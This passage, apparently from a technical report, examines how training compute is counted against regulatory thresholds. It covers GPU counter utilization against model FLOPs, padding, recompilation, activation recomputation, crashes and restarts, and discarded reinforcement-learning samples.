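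In a larger test, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix products with random dimensions, each for five minutes, for every combination of chip and number format. They calculated the true utilization from the known operation count, 2MNK, and the measured speed, then compared it with OFU before and after correcting for padding. To make the correction, they multiplied OFU by 2MNK and divided it by the operation count from Nsight Compute.

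| Chip and format | Mean error before, percentage points | Mean error after | Within 2 points before | Within 2 points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
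| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains nearly all the error in FP16 and FP8. On the GB200, correcting for padding halves the average error in TF32 but hardly changes it in the other formats, and slightly increases it in FP8. The corrected figures there are about one percentage point too low, which Pedersen and colleagues attribute to the overhead of reading the counters 10,000 times a second. Before the correction, padding partly hid this error by raising the readings.

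Stating the error in percentage points also makes it look smaller than it is for jobs with low utilization. An error of two points changes the total by 4% at 50% utilization, but by 10% at 20%, the average training MFU on the Nvidia clusters in the same paper.

A separate comparison on the GB200 suggests that errors may grow as the number format gets smaller. For matrices of side 4,096 and above, the measured speeds in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 were 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10 times the speed in TF32. The speedups calculated from OFU were 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75, which are 4%, 7% and 11% too high. The paper treats this as confirmation that OFU follows changes in precision, which is fair for monitoring, but an 11% error is worth correcting in a compute total.

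The padding correction is needed for model FLOPs but not for hardware FLOPs, which count every operation the chip performed. Model FLOPs also exclude recomputation. To remove both padding and recomputation, the operator needs profiles of the kernels in the job, which routine monitoring doesn't produce.

Nvidia employees ran all of these tests, and Nvidia also makes the chips, the counters and the profiler used for the correction. The reference figure is easier to trust because anyone with the same chip can time a matrix product and calculate 2MNK, so independent researchers could repeat most of the work. The exception is NVFP4, for which Nvidia used an internal benchmark. The tests ran one matrix product at a time, whereas the 608 production jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined combined many kernels with communication and waiting.

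### Pagoda's comparison of formula and profiler

*Pagoda*, from the Indian Institute of Science, provides a check from outside Nvidia, although it also uses Nsight Compute. It compares FLOPs calculated from the layers of five small models with the profiler's counts on an RTX 3090. The models were making predictions, not training. The figures are in billions of FLOPs per batch.

| Model | Formula | Profiler | Profiler ÷ formula |
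|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 526.6 | 579.9 | 1.10 |
| MobileNet v3 (images) | 29.3 | 46.4 | 1.58 |
| YOLO-v8n (object detection) | 565.8 | 545.1 | 0.96 |
| LSTM (text) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,065 | 5,835 | 1.15 |

MobileNet's designers kept its layers narrow to save arithmetic, but padding in the kernels undid much of the saving. In 10 of the model's 15 main blocks, the number of channels is small and not a multiple of 64, while the kernels used tiles of 64 or 128. When the researchers changed one layer so that its channels filled the tiles, the formula and the profiler agreed to within 6% for that layer. This is good evidence that padding caused most of the gap between the two counts.

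BERT is the only transformer in the group, and its 15% gap is well above the padding that Pedersen and colleagues usually found in large matrices. *Pagoda* doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. BERT ran in TF32, the format with the most padding in Nvidia's tests, and its 340 million parameters make it small by current standards. The gap should therefore be smaller for a large language model with well-chosen dimensions.

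The profiler's counts are an imperfect reference. *Pagoda* multiplies the number of tensor instructions by 2,048, which is correct for the larger TF32 instruction, but the smaller one does half as much work. YOLO's count is also lower than the formula's, which padding can't explain. The formula may overestimate the work, or the chip may have used a convolution algorithm that needs fewer multiplications than the textbook method.

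### What the readings leave out

OFU covers only the tensor cores. It leaves out activation functions, normalization and the softmax step in attention, which run on the ordinary cores and together make up about 0.2% of the FLOPs in a transformer layer. On an H100, the ordinary cores can perform at most 256 FLOPs per cycle in each processor block, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' rate. Even if they were fully busy throughout a job with an OFU of 25%, OFU would miss about a fifth of the arithmetic. But a program that ran its matrix products on the ordinary cores would have an OFU close to zero, however much work it did.

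DCGM's separate readings for the ordinary cores would reveal such a program. These readings are harder to convert into FLOPs, because the 32-bit reading also includes integer arithmetic, such as calculating memory addresses.

The counters also don't record which model the work was for. If a GPU trains one model in the morning, generates synthetic data at noon and answers customers' questions in the afternoon, DCGM produces a single series of readings for the day. To match the readings to each task, the operator has to compare their times with the cluster's job records, which may identify a job only by its name and owner. DCGM can report separately on each partition of a GPU, but someone still has to identify what each partition was doing.

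The readings also don't separate useful work from useless work, so an hour of multiplying random numbers looks like an hour of training. The operator controls the monitoring software too, which matters if the total goes to a regulator.

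## Tracking recompilation, changing shapes and recomputation

Hardware counters keep adding as a run goes on, but multiplying a static estimate for one step by the number of steps gives the right total only if every step uses the same program. Developers often lengthen the sequences, change the batch size or restart on different numbers of chips, and each change can produce a new executable with its own cost. The static total is therefore a sum over every executable e that the run used:

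$$C = \sum_e c_e\, n_e,$$

where c_e is the number of FLOPs in one execution and n_e is the number of executions.

Take the earlier model with 100 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens, the last 5% of them in long sequences. If each step processes about 16.8 million tokens, the log might contain these entries:

| Program | Input (sequences × tokens) | FLOPs per execution | Executions | Total FLOPs |
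|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, short sequences | 2,048 × 8,192 | 1.074 × 10^19 | 849,366 | 9.12 × 10^24 |
| Training, long sequences | 128 × 131,072 | 2.087 × 10^19 | 44,703 | 9.33 × 10^23 |
| Evaluation | 2,048 × 8,192 | 3.58 × 10^18 | 1,000 | 3.6 × 10^21 |

The two training programs add up to 1.006 × 10^25 FLOPs, just over the European threshold. A developer who multiplied the FLOP count at the first step by all 894,069 training steps would get 9.60 × 10^24, just under it. The evaluation program runs only the forward pass. The European Commission lets developers leave evaluations out, but they can do so only if the log records what each program was for.

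The log should include a copy of each program and record the software versions, the number formats, any settings compiled into the program, the type and number of chips, and whether the compute figure covers one chip or all of them.

A list of compilations can't replace the count of executions, because it shows when each program was built but not how often it ran. JAX can also load executables that an earlier process saved, so a restarted job may run a program that isn't among its own compilations. The counter also has to be outside the compiled function. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* puts a Python print statement inside a compiled function, and the message appears only when JAX traces the function. A counter in the same place would typically record one execution of the short-sequence program above instead of 849,366.

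### What triggers a recompilation

JAX reuses an executable when the new inputs have the same structure, shapes and number types as before, and the same values for any "static" arguments, which JAX compiles in as constants. The values in ordinary arrays don't affect this. In Google's example, batches of shape 32 × 128 and 16 × 128 need separate executables. Shapes often change by accident because the last batch in a pass through the data is smaller than the others.

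Some recompilations leave the arithmetic unchanged. JAX's guide to slow compilation warns against defining a function inside another function that the program calls repeatedly. Each call to the outer function creates a new inner function object, and JAX identifies functions by their objects, so it traces the same operations again. A developer can merge the log entries for these recompilations after confirming that the programs are identical.

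Two JAX settings help find recompilations. `jax_log_compiles` logs each compilation with the function's name and input shapes, and `jax_explain_cache_misses` adds the reason JAX couldn't reuse earlier work. In one sample entry in the guide, XLA took 10.2 seconds to compile a function with an input of `bfloat16[16,16,2048]`. The developer should turn both settings on before the run, since JAX otherwise records compilation times only as debug messages. The log may also contain many tiny compilations, because JAX compiles operations outside a compiled function one by one, for every new shape. These are common while a program sets up its weights and add very little to the total.

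PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, attaches conditions called guards to each compiled version of a function and recompiles the function when no existing version's guards hold. If recompilation logging is on, the log shows which guard failed. In an example from PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting*, the guard required a dimension to have size 3, but the tensor's had size 4.

By default, the guards also check the exact values of ordinary Python numbers. PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025) shows how a learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the parameter updates during training, can force a recompilation even though the number of operations stays the same. A step counter stored in the model can force one on every call.

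After compiling eight versions of a function, the default limit, PyTorch stops compiling new ones. It still uses the old versions when their guards hold, and runs the function one operation at a time when they don't. Steps run this way have no executable of their own, so a sum over compiled programs would leave them out. A developer can count them with FlopCounterMode, but should do so on a separate copy of the step. According to PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* documentation, the counter by default counts Triton kernels without executing them, which would corrupt a real training step.

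PyTorch can also build one executable that accepts many shapes. It normally treats shapes as fixed at first, then attempts to allow for variation after the first mismatch. The number of operations such an executable performs depends on the input shapes, so the log has to record them each time it runs. In recommendation models, for example, the dimensions of the data vary from batch to batch. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes one setup in which no recompilation took place after the first 50 iterations. The set of compiled programs was fixed from then on, but the same program can still perform different numbers of operations on different batches.

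### Trial runs of kernels

Compilation runs mainly on the host CPU and uses almost none of the accelerator's arithmetic, except during autotuning, when the compiler or a kernel library runs several candidate kernels on the accelerator and keeps the fastest. XLA does this partway through compilation to choose algorithms for matrix products and convolutions, and tile sizes for the kernels it generates with Triton, according to OpenXLA.

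Kernel libraries do their own tuning. Tokamax, a library for JAX described in OpenXLA's *Autotuning and Heuristics*, searches every configuration that an operation allows. FlashInfer, a library used mostly for generating text, can benchmark every candidate the first time an operation runs on a new shape. This benchmarking would matter for a developer who generates synthetic data or answers for reinforcement learning.

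The accelerator's counters include all these trials, while a static count of the finished program includes only the kernel the compiler chose. For a long run the difference is usually negligible. Suppose the compiler tries 100 versions of each matrix product in a layer, ten times each. The trials do as much arithmetic as 1,000 layers. The example model has 80 layers, so this equals 12.5 of its 894,069 training steps, or 0.0014%. Repeating the trials after 1,000 restarts would raise the share to 1.4%. In an experiment of 100 steps, one round of trials would add 12.5%, so a comparison of the two methods on a short run should leave out the start.

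According to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*, restarting a job can repeat the autotuning trials because XLA saves the results only if the developer supplies a directory for them. *Optimizing Effective Training Time* reports that compiling a large recommendation model can take over an hour, partly because custom Triton kernels give the autotuner more versions to try, and that the delay can recur after a failure.

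XLA can compile a program for a GPU that isn't present by using a file that describes the chip, but OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* notes that this takes extra preparation when compilation involves autotuning. A checker could also use the developer's saved tuning results to reproduce the same choice of kernels without owning the same hardware.

### Padding to a fixed length

Developers can avoid most recompilations by keeping the shapes constant. They usually pad short sequences with filler tokens and use a mask to keep the filler from affecting the result, but the chip still does the arithmetic on the filler. Google's tutorial pads three sequences of 3, 8 and 2 numbers to 16 each so that they can share one executable, which means 73% of the positions it processes are padding.

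Padding a 1,000-token sequence to 2,048 tokens makes it 2.05 times as long. The linear layers treat each token separately, so their cost rises by the same factor. Full attention compares every token with every other, so its cost rises by 2.048², or 4.19. For one layer of width 4,096, the formulas from Korthikanti and colleagues give these costs for the forward pass:

| Part of the layer | FLOPs at 1,000 tokens | FLOPs at 2,048 tokens | Ratio |
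|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 4.03 × 10^11 | 8.25 × 10^11 | 2.05 |
| Full attention | 1.64 × 10^10 | 6.87 × 10^10 | 4.19 |
| Whole layer | 4.19 × 10^11 | 8.93 × 10^11 | 2.13 |

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass in both cases, so the ratios are the same for a complete training step. This padding is in addition to the tile padding inside kernels, which typically adds only a few per cent.

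Bucketing wastes less compute because the developer chooses a few lengths, such as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and pads each sequence only to the next one up. A 1,000-token sequence is padded to 1,024, so the linear layers perform 2.4% more operations than necessary and attention 4.9% more. Each bucket has its own executable and its own line in the log. A developer who measured the operations for the largest bucket and applied that figure to every step could overstate the total severalfold.

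Google's TPUs depend heavily on fixed shapes. *TorchTPU* (2026), which describes a way to run PyTorch on them, says that, without padding, every new shape forces PyTorch to recompile the whole model. It also describes an alternative under development, in which the programmer sets a maximum size and the program receives the real size alongside a padded block of memory, so a single executable serves every size up to the maximum. A static count of that executable would have to use the maximum unless the real sizes were also supplied.

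### Packing several sequences together

Developers can also place several sequences end to end to fill a fixed length. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes training on video with a budget of 1.5 million tokens per packed sequence. Each packed sequence can hold several clips in the first two training stages and holds one clip in the third.

Packing removes most of the padding but makes attention harder to count. If tokens attend only within their own clip, ten clips of 150,000 tokens need a tenth of the attention arithmetic of one clip of 1.5 million, although the linear layers need the same amount in both cases. A formula that uses the packed length as the sequence length would overstate the attention arithmetic for the ten shorter clips by a factor of ten.

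PyTorch's counter can use the real sequence lengths. In Debian's copy of the counter's source code, *flop_counter.py*, the formula for packed attention reads the boundaries between sequences, counts the operations for each sequence and adds them up. When the boundaries contain no real data, as in a dry run on tensors without contents, it assumes that every sequence is as long as the longest one.

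For a pack of sequences with 1,800, 100 and 100 tokens, the dry run would count almost three times as much attention compute as the live run. Neither count accounts for a causal mask, so both can be about twice the attention compute required for a language model.

The main counting methods therefore use different lengths:

| Method | Length that determines the count |
|---|---|
| Parameter formula | Whichever length and token count the developer enters |
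| Lowered or compiled XLA program with fixed shapes | Padded length |
| FlopCounterMode, ordinary operators | The tensor's own length, including any padding |
| FlopCounterMode, packed attention in a live run | Real length of each sequence |
| FlopCounterMode, packed attention in a dry run | Length of the longest sequence, for all of them |
| Runtime count | Whatever the kernels processed |

The parameter formula is the easiest to misuse here. A developer who counts tokens as steps times batch size times sequence length includes padding, while one who takes the count from the dataset leaves it out. If half the positions are padding, the first figure is twice the second. Only the second gives model FLOPs, because training doesn't mathematically require any computation on padding. A runtime count can also fall below the padded figure if an attention kernel skips blocks that contain only padding.

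### Branches and experts

Data can also change which operations run. JAX has two common ways to write a choice. With `where`, the chip computes both alternatives and then selects from the results, so a static count should include both. With `cond`, the chip normally executes only the selected branch. But if the developer uses JAX's `vmap` to apply the function to a batch, JAX may turn `cond` into a selection, and then both branches run for every example. The developer should therefore check the lowered program rather than the Python code. If a real branch remains, an accurate total requires a record of how often the program took each side.

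In mixture-of-experts models, the data determine how many tokens each expert receives. Many implementations keep the shapes fixed by giving every expert the same number of slots. They fill unused slots with zeros and drop tokens that don't fit, so those tokens pass to the next layer without going through the expert.

Suppose 8,000 tokens each go to one of eight experts, and each expert has 1,250 slots. One popular expert receives 2,000 tokens and drops 750 of them, and the other seven process the remaining 6,000. The parameter formula counts all 8,000 tokens as processed. The compiled program contains matrix products with a total of 10,000 rows, and the chip executes all of them. Only 7,250 tokens went through an expert, so the chip executed 38% more arithmetic than those tokens needed. The number of dropped tokens can't be determined from the shapes or the hardware counters, so the developer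 has to record it during training.

Other implementations let the experts' batches vary in size and drop no tokens. The total number of operations is then easier to calculate, because each expert performs operations in proportion to the number of tokens it processes, and the experts together process all 8,000 tokens however unevenly the model distributes them. An uneven distribution can leave some chips idle while others finish, which lowers utilization, but it changes the number of operations only through tile padding.

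### Activation recomputation

If the forward pass costs F, the backward pass costs 2F and a normal training step costs 3F. With full recomputation, the software keeps only the input to each block of the model and runs the block's forward pass again when the backward pass reaches it. The step then costs

$$F + F + 2F = 4F.$$

*Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes an earlier family of world models (models that generate video of physical scenes), also puts the increase at roughly 33% for its default policy. If the developer repeats only a fraction r of the forward pass, the step takes (3 + r)F operations, and 6ND becomes (6 + 2r)ND.

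Selective recomputation repeats only some operations, but the term doesn't specify which. Korthikanti and colleagues repeat the core of the attention calculation, because its intermediate results take up a lot of memory and, on sequences of 2,048 tokens, take little compute to reproduce. *Cosmos 3* instead keeps the output of attention in memory, because on its much longer sequences attention takes a lot of compute to repeat and its output is comparatively small. A checker who reads only that a run used "selective recomputation" therefore can't tell how much recomputation to add.

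Korthikanti and colleagues put the added FLOPs at 2.7% for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters. These figures appear to come from the formula discussed earlier, which seems to count the repeated attention products three times. Counting them once gives about 0.9% and 0.5%.

Running time is a poor measure of how many operations a chip performed. In the same paper, full recomputation raised the time for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, although it adds only about 33% to the arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues attribute the difference to an optimization that overlaps communication with part of the backward pass. Selective recomputation raised the layer's time by 7%.

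The parameter formula omits recomputation unless the developer raises the coefficient. The lowered program includes recomputation that the developer requested, and the compiled program can also include recomputation that XLA added to save memory.

A restart on fewer chips can make the compiler add recomputation of its own, because each chip then has to hold more data. The model, the total batch and the estimate from the lowered program all stay the same, but the chips do more arithmetic. XLA can also duplicate an operation when fusing it into several others, and a later stage may merge the duplicates. Developers who want hardware FLOPs should therefore record the compiled program's FLOP estimate after every compilation. To check that estimate, they can compile a training step with and without requested recomputation. If the model fits in memory both ways, full recomputation should raise the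 estimate by about a third.

FlopCounterMode counts a smaller kind of recomputation even if the developer hasn't asked for any. Modern attention kernels save memory by discarding the table of scores between tokens and calculating it again in the backward pass. PyTorch's formula includes this, so it counts two matrix products in attention's forward pass and five in the backward pass. That total of seven is one more than the training mathematics requires. Full recomputation repeats the two forward products as well, which makes nine, or 50% more than the required six. On the example model's sequences of 131,072 tokens, where attention is about half the work, full recomputation with such a kernel would add about 42% to the model FLOPs instead of 33%.

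Pedersen and colleagues found a case in which a framework had left recomputation out. A world model with 8 billion parameters was training on 256 GB200 GPUs, and its framework reported an MFU of 26%. The hardware counters gave an OFU of 34%, a gap too large for tile padding to explain. The framework's formula assumed 3F per step, but the run used activation recomputation. After the researchers counted the repeated work, the framework's figure rose to 33%. (Strictly, that figure is an HFU.)

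A full extra forward pass would raise 26% by a third, to 34.7%. The 33% figure is slightly lower, and rounding can't account for the whole difference. A rise from 26% to 33% corresponds to repeating about 80% of the forward pass, perhaps because some parts of the model lay outside the recomputed blocks. Tile padding of 2–3% would produce roughly the remaining one-point difference between 33% and 34%.

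This is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because it comes from a single run and the researchers corrected the formula after seeing the hardware figure. The effect on a total is still large. If the run used BF16 throughout, a day of training would come to 1.4 × 10^22 model FLOPs at 26% and 1.9 × 10^22 hardware FLOPs at 34%.

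## Accounting for failed steps, restarts and discarded work

Chips also run whole steps that contribute nothing to the finished model, because a machine crashes or the developer rewinds the run or abandons a branch. This differs from activation recomputation, which repeats arithmetic within a successful step. A runtime count includes these wasted steps, but a static total includes them only if the developer's count of steps or tokens does.

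Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- steps started: every step on which the chips began work, including those that a crash cut short;
- steps completed: steps whose arithmetic the chips finished, whatever happened to the result;
- steps kept: completed steps whose updates are part of the final model's history;
- tokens credited: the training tokens that the developer reports for the steps kept.

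*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model in two runs. The first run reached step 3,009, but the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) for that step was corrupt, so the second run resumed from step 2,909. It continued to step 5,184, and the developers released the checkpoint from step 5,161. The two runs completed 3,009 + 2,275 = 5,284 steps, of which 5,161 contributed to the released model. The second run calculated the model's error only on the answers in the training data, not the questions, so counting only the answer tokens would give a lower total than the chips processed.

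| Method | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Parameter formula | Tokens credited |
| Cost per step × final step number | Steps kept |
| Cost per step × step entries in every run's log | Steps completed |
| Runtime count | Steps started, including the finished part of interrupted ones |

Either of the two middle rows could be described as "the number of steps in the log". Checkpoints often store the step counter along with the weights, so when a run returns to step 2,909, its counter does too, and the final count includes each repeated step only once. A running FLOP total saved in the checkpoint would also return to its earlier value.

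### Work lost in crashes

In most large runs all the chips work in lockstep, so one failed machine stops the job. The developer restarts it from the last checkpoint and repeats every step since then. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints. With one failure every M hours of computing and a checkpoint every I hours, the lost share of computing time is about

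$$\frac{I}{2M}.$$

If a training run fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, it loses an average of about 15 minutes of work per failure, or 8% of computing time. Both intervals are realistic, though they don't come from a single run. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours when Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs, and give 30 minutes as an example of a checkpoint interval.

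The example model with 100 billion parameters needs 9.60 × 10^24 FLOPs for the retained steps if it is trained entirely on sequences of 8,192 tokens. At this failure rate the chips would execute 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is over the European threshold even without counting tile padding or activation recomputation.

The same estimate can be made without timing data. Each failure loses, on average, half a checkpoint interval of work, so the lost share is roughly the number of restarts divided by twice the number of checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers five months of training on 504 GPUs in 2025, with 20 restarts and 406 checkpoint saves. That gives a loss of about 2.5%, if the saves were evenly spaced and every restart lost work. A checker could ask a developer for these two counts and learn very little about the model from them.

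The simple formula fails when crashes are frequent. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, getting through one checkpoint interval takes M(e^{I/M} − 1) hours of computing on average, and the lost share is

$$1 - \frac{I/M}{e^{I/M}-1}.$$

For the example above this gives 8.1%, almost the same as before. But Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. With checkpoints every 30 minutes, 61% of the computing would be lost, so developers of such large runs must save far more often. Wan and colleagues' system keeps copies in the machines' own memory and can save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead, so a crash loses little more than the step in progress.

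### What goodput figures reveal

Developers seldom publish how many FLOPs they lost. They more often publish goodput, also called effective training time, which is the share of a run's duration spent on productive training. The rest includes repeated steps, but also time spent detecting a failure, replacing a machine and reloading the model, when the chips do almost no arithmetic. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training performance, counts initialization, recovery and checkpoint saving as interruptions. Where goodput excludes repeated steps, the remaining share of the run is an upper limit on the discarded share of computing time.

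Recent figures vary widely. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, put goodput for the largest job at 97%, up from 85% with earlier methods. Google had begun keeping spare copies of the model in memory so that a job could recover directly from them.

| Run | Chips | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, reported in 2025 | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% over three months |
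| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Beam pre-training, 2026 | 6,144 GPUs | 77.0% over 21.9 days |
| Beam pre-training, last fifth of the steps | 6,144 GPUs | 92.3% over 3.4 days |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough detail to estimate how much of the lost time involved arithmetic. The unproductive 23% comes to 5.0 days. The company, Reflection, used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the median recovery took 9.7 minutes, which accounts for about another 0.7 days. That leaves roughly 2.6 days for repeated steps and unusually slow recoveries, so repeated steps may have taken up to about 13% of computing time. The parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for the 23.8 trillion tokens credited to Beam's pre-training, so the chips may have executed as many as 3.9 × 10^24.

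The true figure is probably lower. After each restart the job ran slowly at first, taking a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered, and the steps lost in those cases made up a larger share of the job's time than of its FLOPs.

Goodput can mislead more at larger scales. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a conventional job would spend 10 of every 18 minutes restarting, which leaves 44% effective training time. A runtime count for such a job would not be twice the static total, because the chips are mostly idle during a restart. (The 44% also leaves out steps repeated from the last checkpoint.)

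They propose dividing the chips into several replicas of the model and restarting only the replica with the failed machine, which they calculate would raise effective time to 80%. Because the healthy replicas carry on while the other recovers, a step can be complete and kept even though it covers less data than usual. If one of 25 replicas is missing, the step processes 4% fewer tokens, so a developer who multiplies steps by the normal batch size will count too many tokens.

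### Rewinds and skipped updates

Developers also discard steps on purpose, usually after a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. Google's 2022 PaLM model had about 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. In total, they discarded at least 2,000 steps.

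Outsiders can rarely look for discarded steps, because few developers publish their logs. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, however, has released the training logs and intermediate checkpoints for all six models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Converting discarded steps into FLOPs also requires the batch size at the time, since a step of one model can contain many times the work of a step of another.

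Rewinding a training run may not stop loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, but more spikes followed. The researchers suspect that the instability lies in the model's parameters and the optimizer's state. If so, a developer may have to discard several attempts at the same stretch of training.

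Engineers also roll back healthy runs to test new code. Across 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, manual restarts to change code or data made up 17.3% of incidents. Engineers sometimes repeated several steps to confirm that the new version reproduced the same losses exactly. When simpler checks fail to find a faulty machine, Wan and colleagues' system replays a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines until the fault shows up. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs needed these replays, but the counters on the chips count them as ordinary work.

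Skipped updates are harder to spot because the run never stops. Training in FP16 often multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. If the largest gradients then overflow, the software drops the update and continues with the next batch. By that point the chips have finished the forward and backward passes, so a skipped update takes nearly as much compute as a successful one. *CropCop* (2026), a report on a small model that recognizes plant diseases, records ten skipped updates, none of which advanced the optimizer's state. They would be missing from a count of optimizer steps but included in a count of batches read. This example is weak evidence of the rate in large language models. Most of them train in BF16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so overflow should be much rarer.

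Faulty hardware can spoil training steps even when no overflow occurs. Numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without an error message, caused 5.5% of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. A multiplication uses the same number of FLOPs even if its result is wrong, and the developer may have to discard all the work that followed it.

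### Branches of a run

A final model can come from several training branches. The K2-Horizon developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of their largest model from the same checkpoint, then merged the weights. All five branches are part of the merged model's history, but each branch's step number covers only its own steps.

Beam's developers also trained expert models, but combined them by distillation. They started a new student model from an earlier checkpoint and trained it to match two experts. The student's weights don't descend from the experts' weights, so counting only the steps that led to the final weights would omit the experts' reinforcement learning. That training used about 10,500 GPUs for around four weeks, or 2.2 times as many GPU-days as the pre-training. Whether it belongs in the total depends on the rule for teacher models.

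### Samples that reinforcement learning throws away

Reinforcement learning discards work even when nothing fails. In a common method, the model answers each prompt several times and learns from the differences between the rewards. If every answer earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from, and the developer often drops the whole group. With eight independent answers, each correct with probability p, this happens with probability

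$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

The figure is 0.8% for a prompt that the model gets right half the time and 43% for one it gets right 90% of the time, so the waste grows as the model gets better at its training problems. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found an unexpectedly high proportion of such prompts when training small models to use software tools.

To keep the batch size steady, developers generate replacements. *ReNCE* (2026) samples and filters prompts repeatedly until the training batch is full, and gets better results when it also drops prompts that the model answers correctly more than half the time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for this stage of training, describes dropping groups of samples that miss a time limit, and groups that are stale because the model has changed too much since it generated them. The software logs how many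 it drops for each reason. A developer who wants an accurate static total should keep those logs.

At 2N FLOPs for each generated token and 6N for each training token, a developer who discards a fraction f of the generated tokens and uses no reference model spends, for each token that reaches training,

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-f} + 6\right) N \text{ FLOPs.}$$

This is 8N if no samples are discarded and 9.5N, or 19% more, if 43% are. *EFRame* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an extra round of sampling on hard problems keeps only the correct answers and discards over 95% of the samples. At 95%, the compute is 46N, and a formula based on the training tokens would give only 17% of that. These figures apply only to the extra round, in a research-scale experiment.

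Indirect evidence suggests that ordinary filtering can also be wasteful. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one method of predicting which prompts will be informative needed 83% fewer samples than the usual approach of generating first and filtering afterwards. Rates in large commercial runs could be quite different.

Beam's developers discarded answers that exceeded a deadline. When a machine failed partway through an answer, they restarted the answer from the original prompt. One fault that took down several racks caused the loss of about 7% of the groups in a batch. The developers also updated the model during long tasks, and after an update the model had to reprocess the whole conversation at its next turn. For much of the run, fresh input tokens outnumbered generated tokens. During those periods, counting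 2N FLOPs for each generated token would miss more than half of the parameter arithmetic in generation, even if the developers kept every answer.

### Readings lost in a crash

A runtime count can also be too low, because a crash can destroy counter readings that the monitoring software has not yet copied to another machine. The average loss follows the same rule as for checkpoints, with the time between copies in place of the time between saves. Pedersen and colleagues collected readings every 30 seconds. With one failure every three hours, that would leave at most 0.14% of the computing time uncounted, even if every chip in the job lost its latest readings. If each machine instead stored its readings locally and copied them to another machine once an hour, the loss could reach 17%.

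Exporting every 30 minutes could lose about 8% of the readings, the same share as the repeated steps in the earlier example. The runtime count would then match a static total for the steps kept, because the missing readings would happen to offset the discarded work.

If the developer counts missing utilization readings as zeros, the total will be too low if the chips were working at the time, as they can be while DCGM is paused. Multiplying the average utilization by the full duration makes the total too high if the chips were idle while the job restarted. The log should therefore mark missing readings as missing and record when each job stopped and resumed.

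A total based on the chips present at the end of a run would also miss the work of machines removed earlier. ByteDance's system, for example, sometimes removes a whole group of machines to get rid of one faulty one, and replaces them with standby machines. Restarts can also split a run into many separate jobs, as in one ByteDance run on 1,000 GPUs that consisted of 28 jobs in ten days.

Data chosen for checking accuracy may also be unsuitable for calculating a total. When Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with MFU over 711 hours of a training run on 6,144 GPUs, they included only jobs that had OFU data and reported their throughput at least every 90 seconds. This filter is sensible for a comparison, but a total would also need to include the compute used by the excluded jobs.

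### From the final run to the whole project

Published compute figures often leave out failed launches and experiments. *HobbyLM* (2026), a report on a small language model trained on four GPUs, is unusually clear about what it leaves out. Its total of 304 GPU-hours excludes failed launches, checks, evaluation, post-training and experiments with a smaller model.

Across a whole company, the excluded work can be larger than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the estimated cost of training released models with three companies' spending on R&D compute.

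| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and failures. Much of it was useful, so these ratios don't measure waste.

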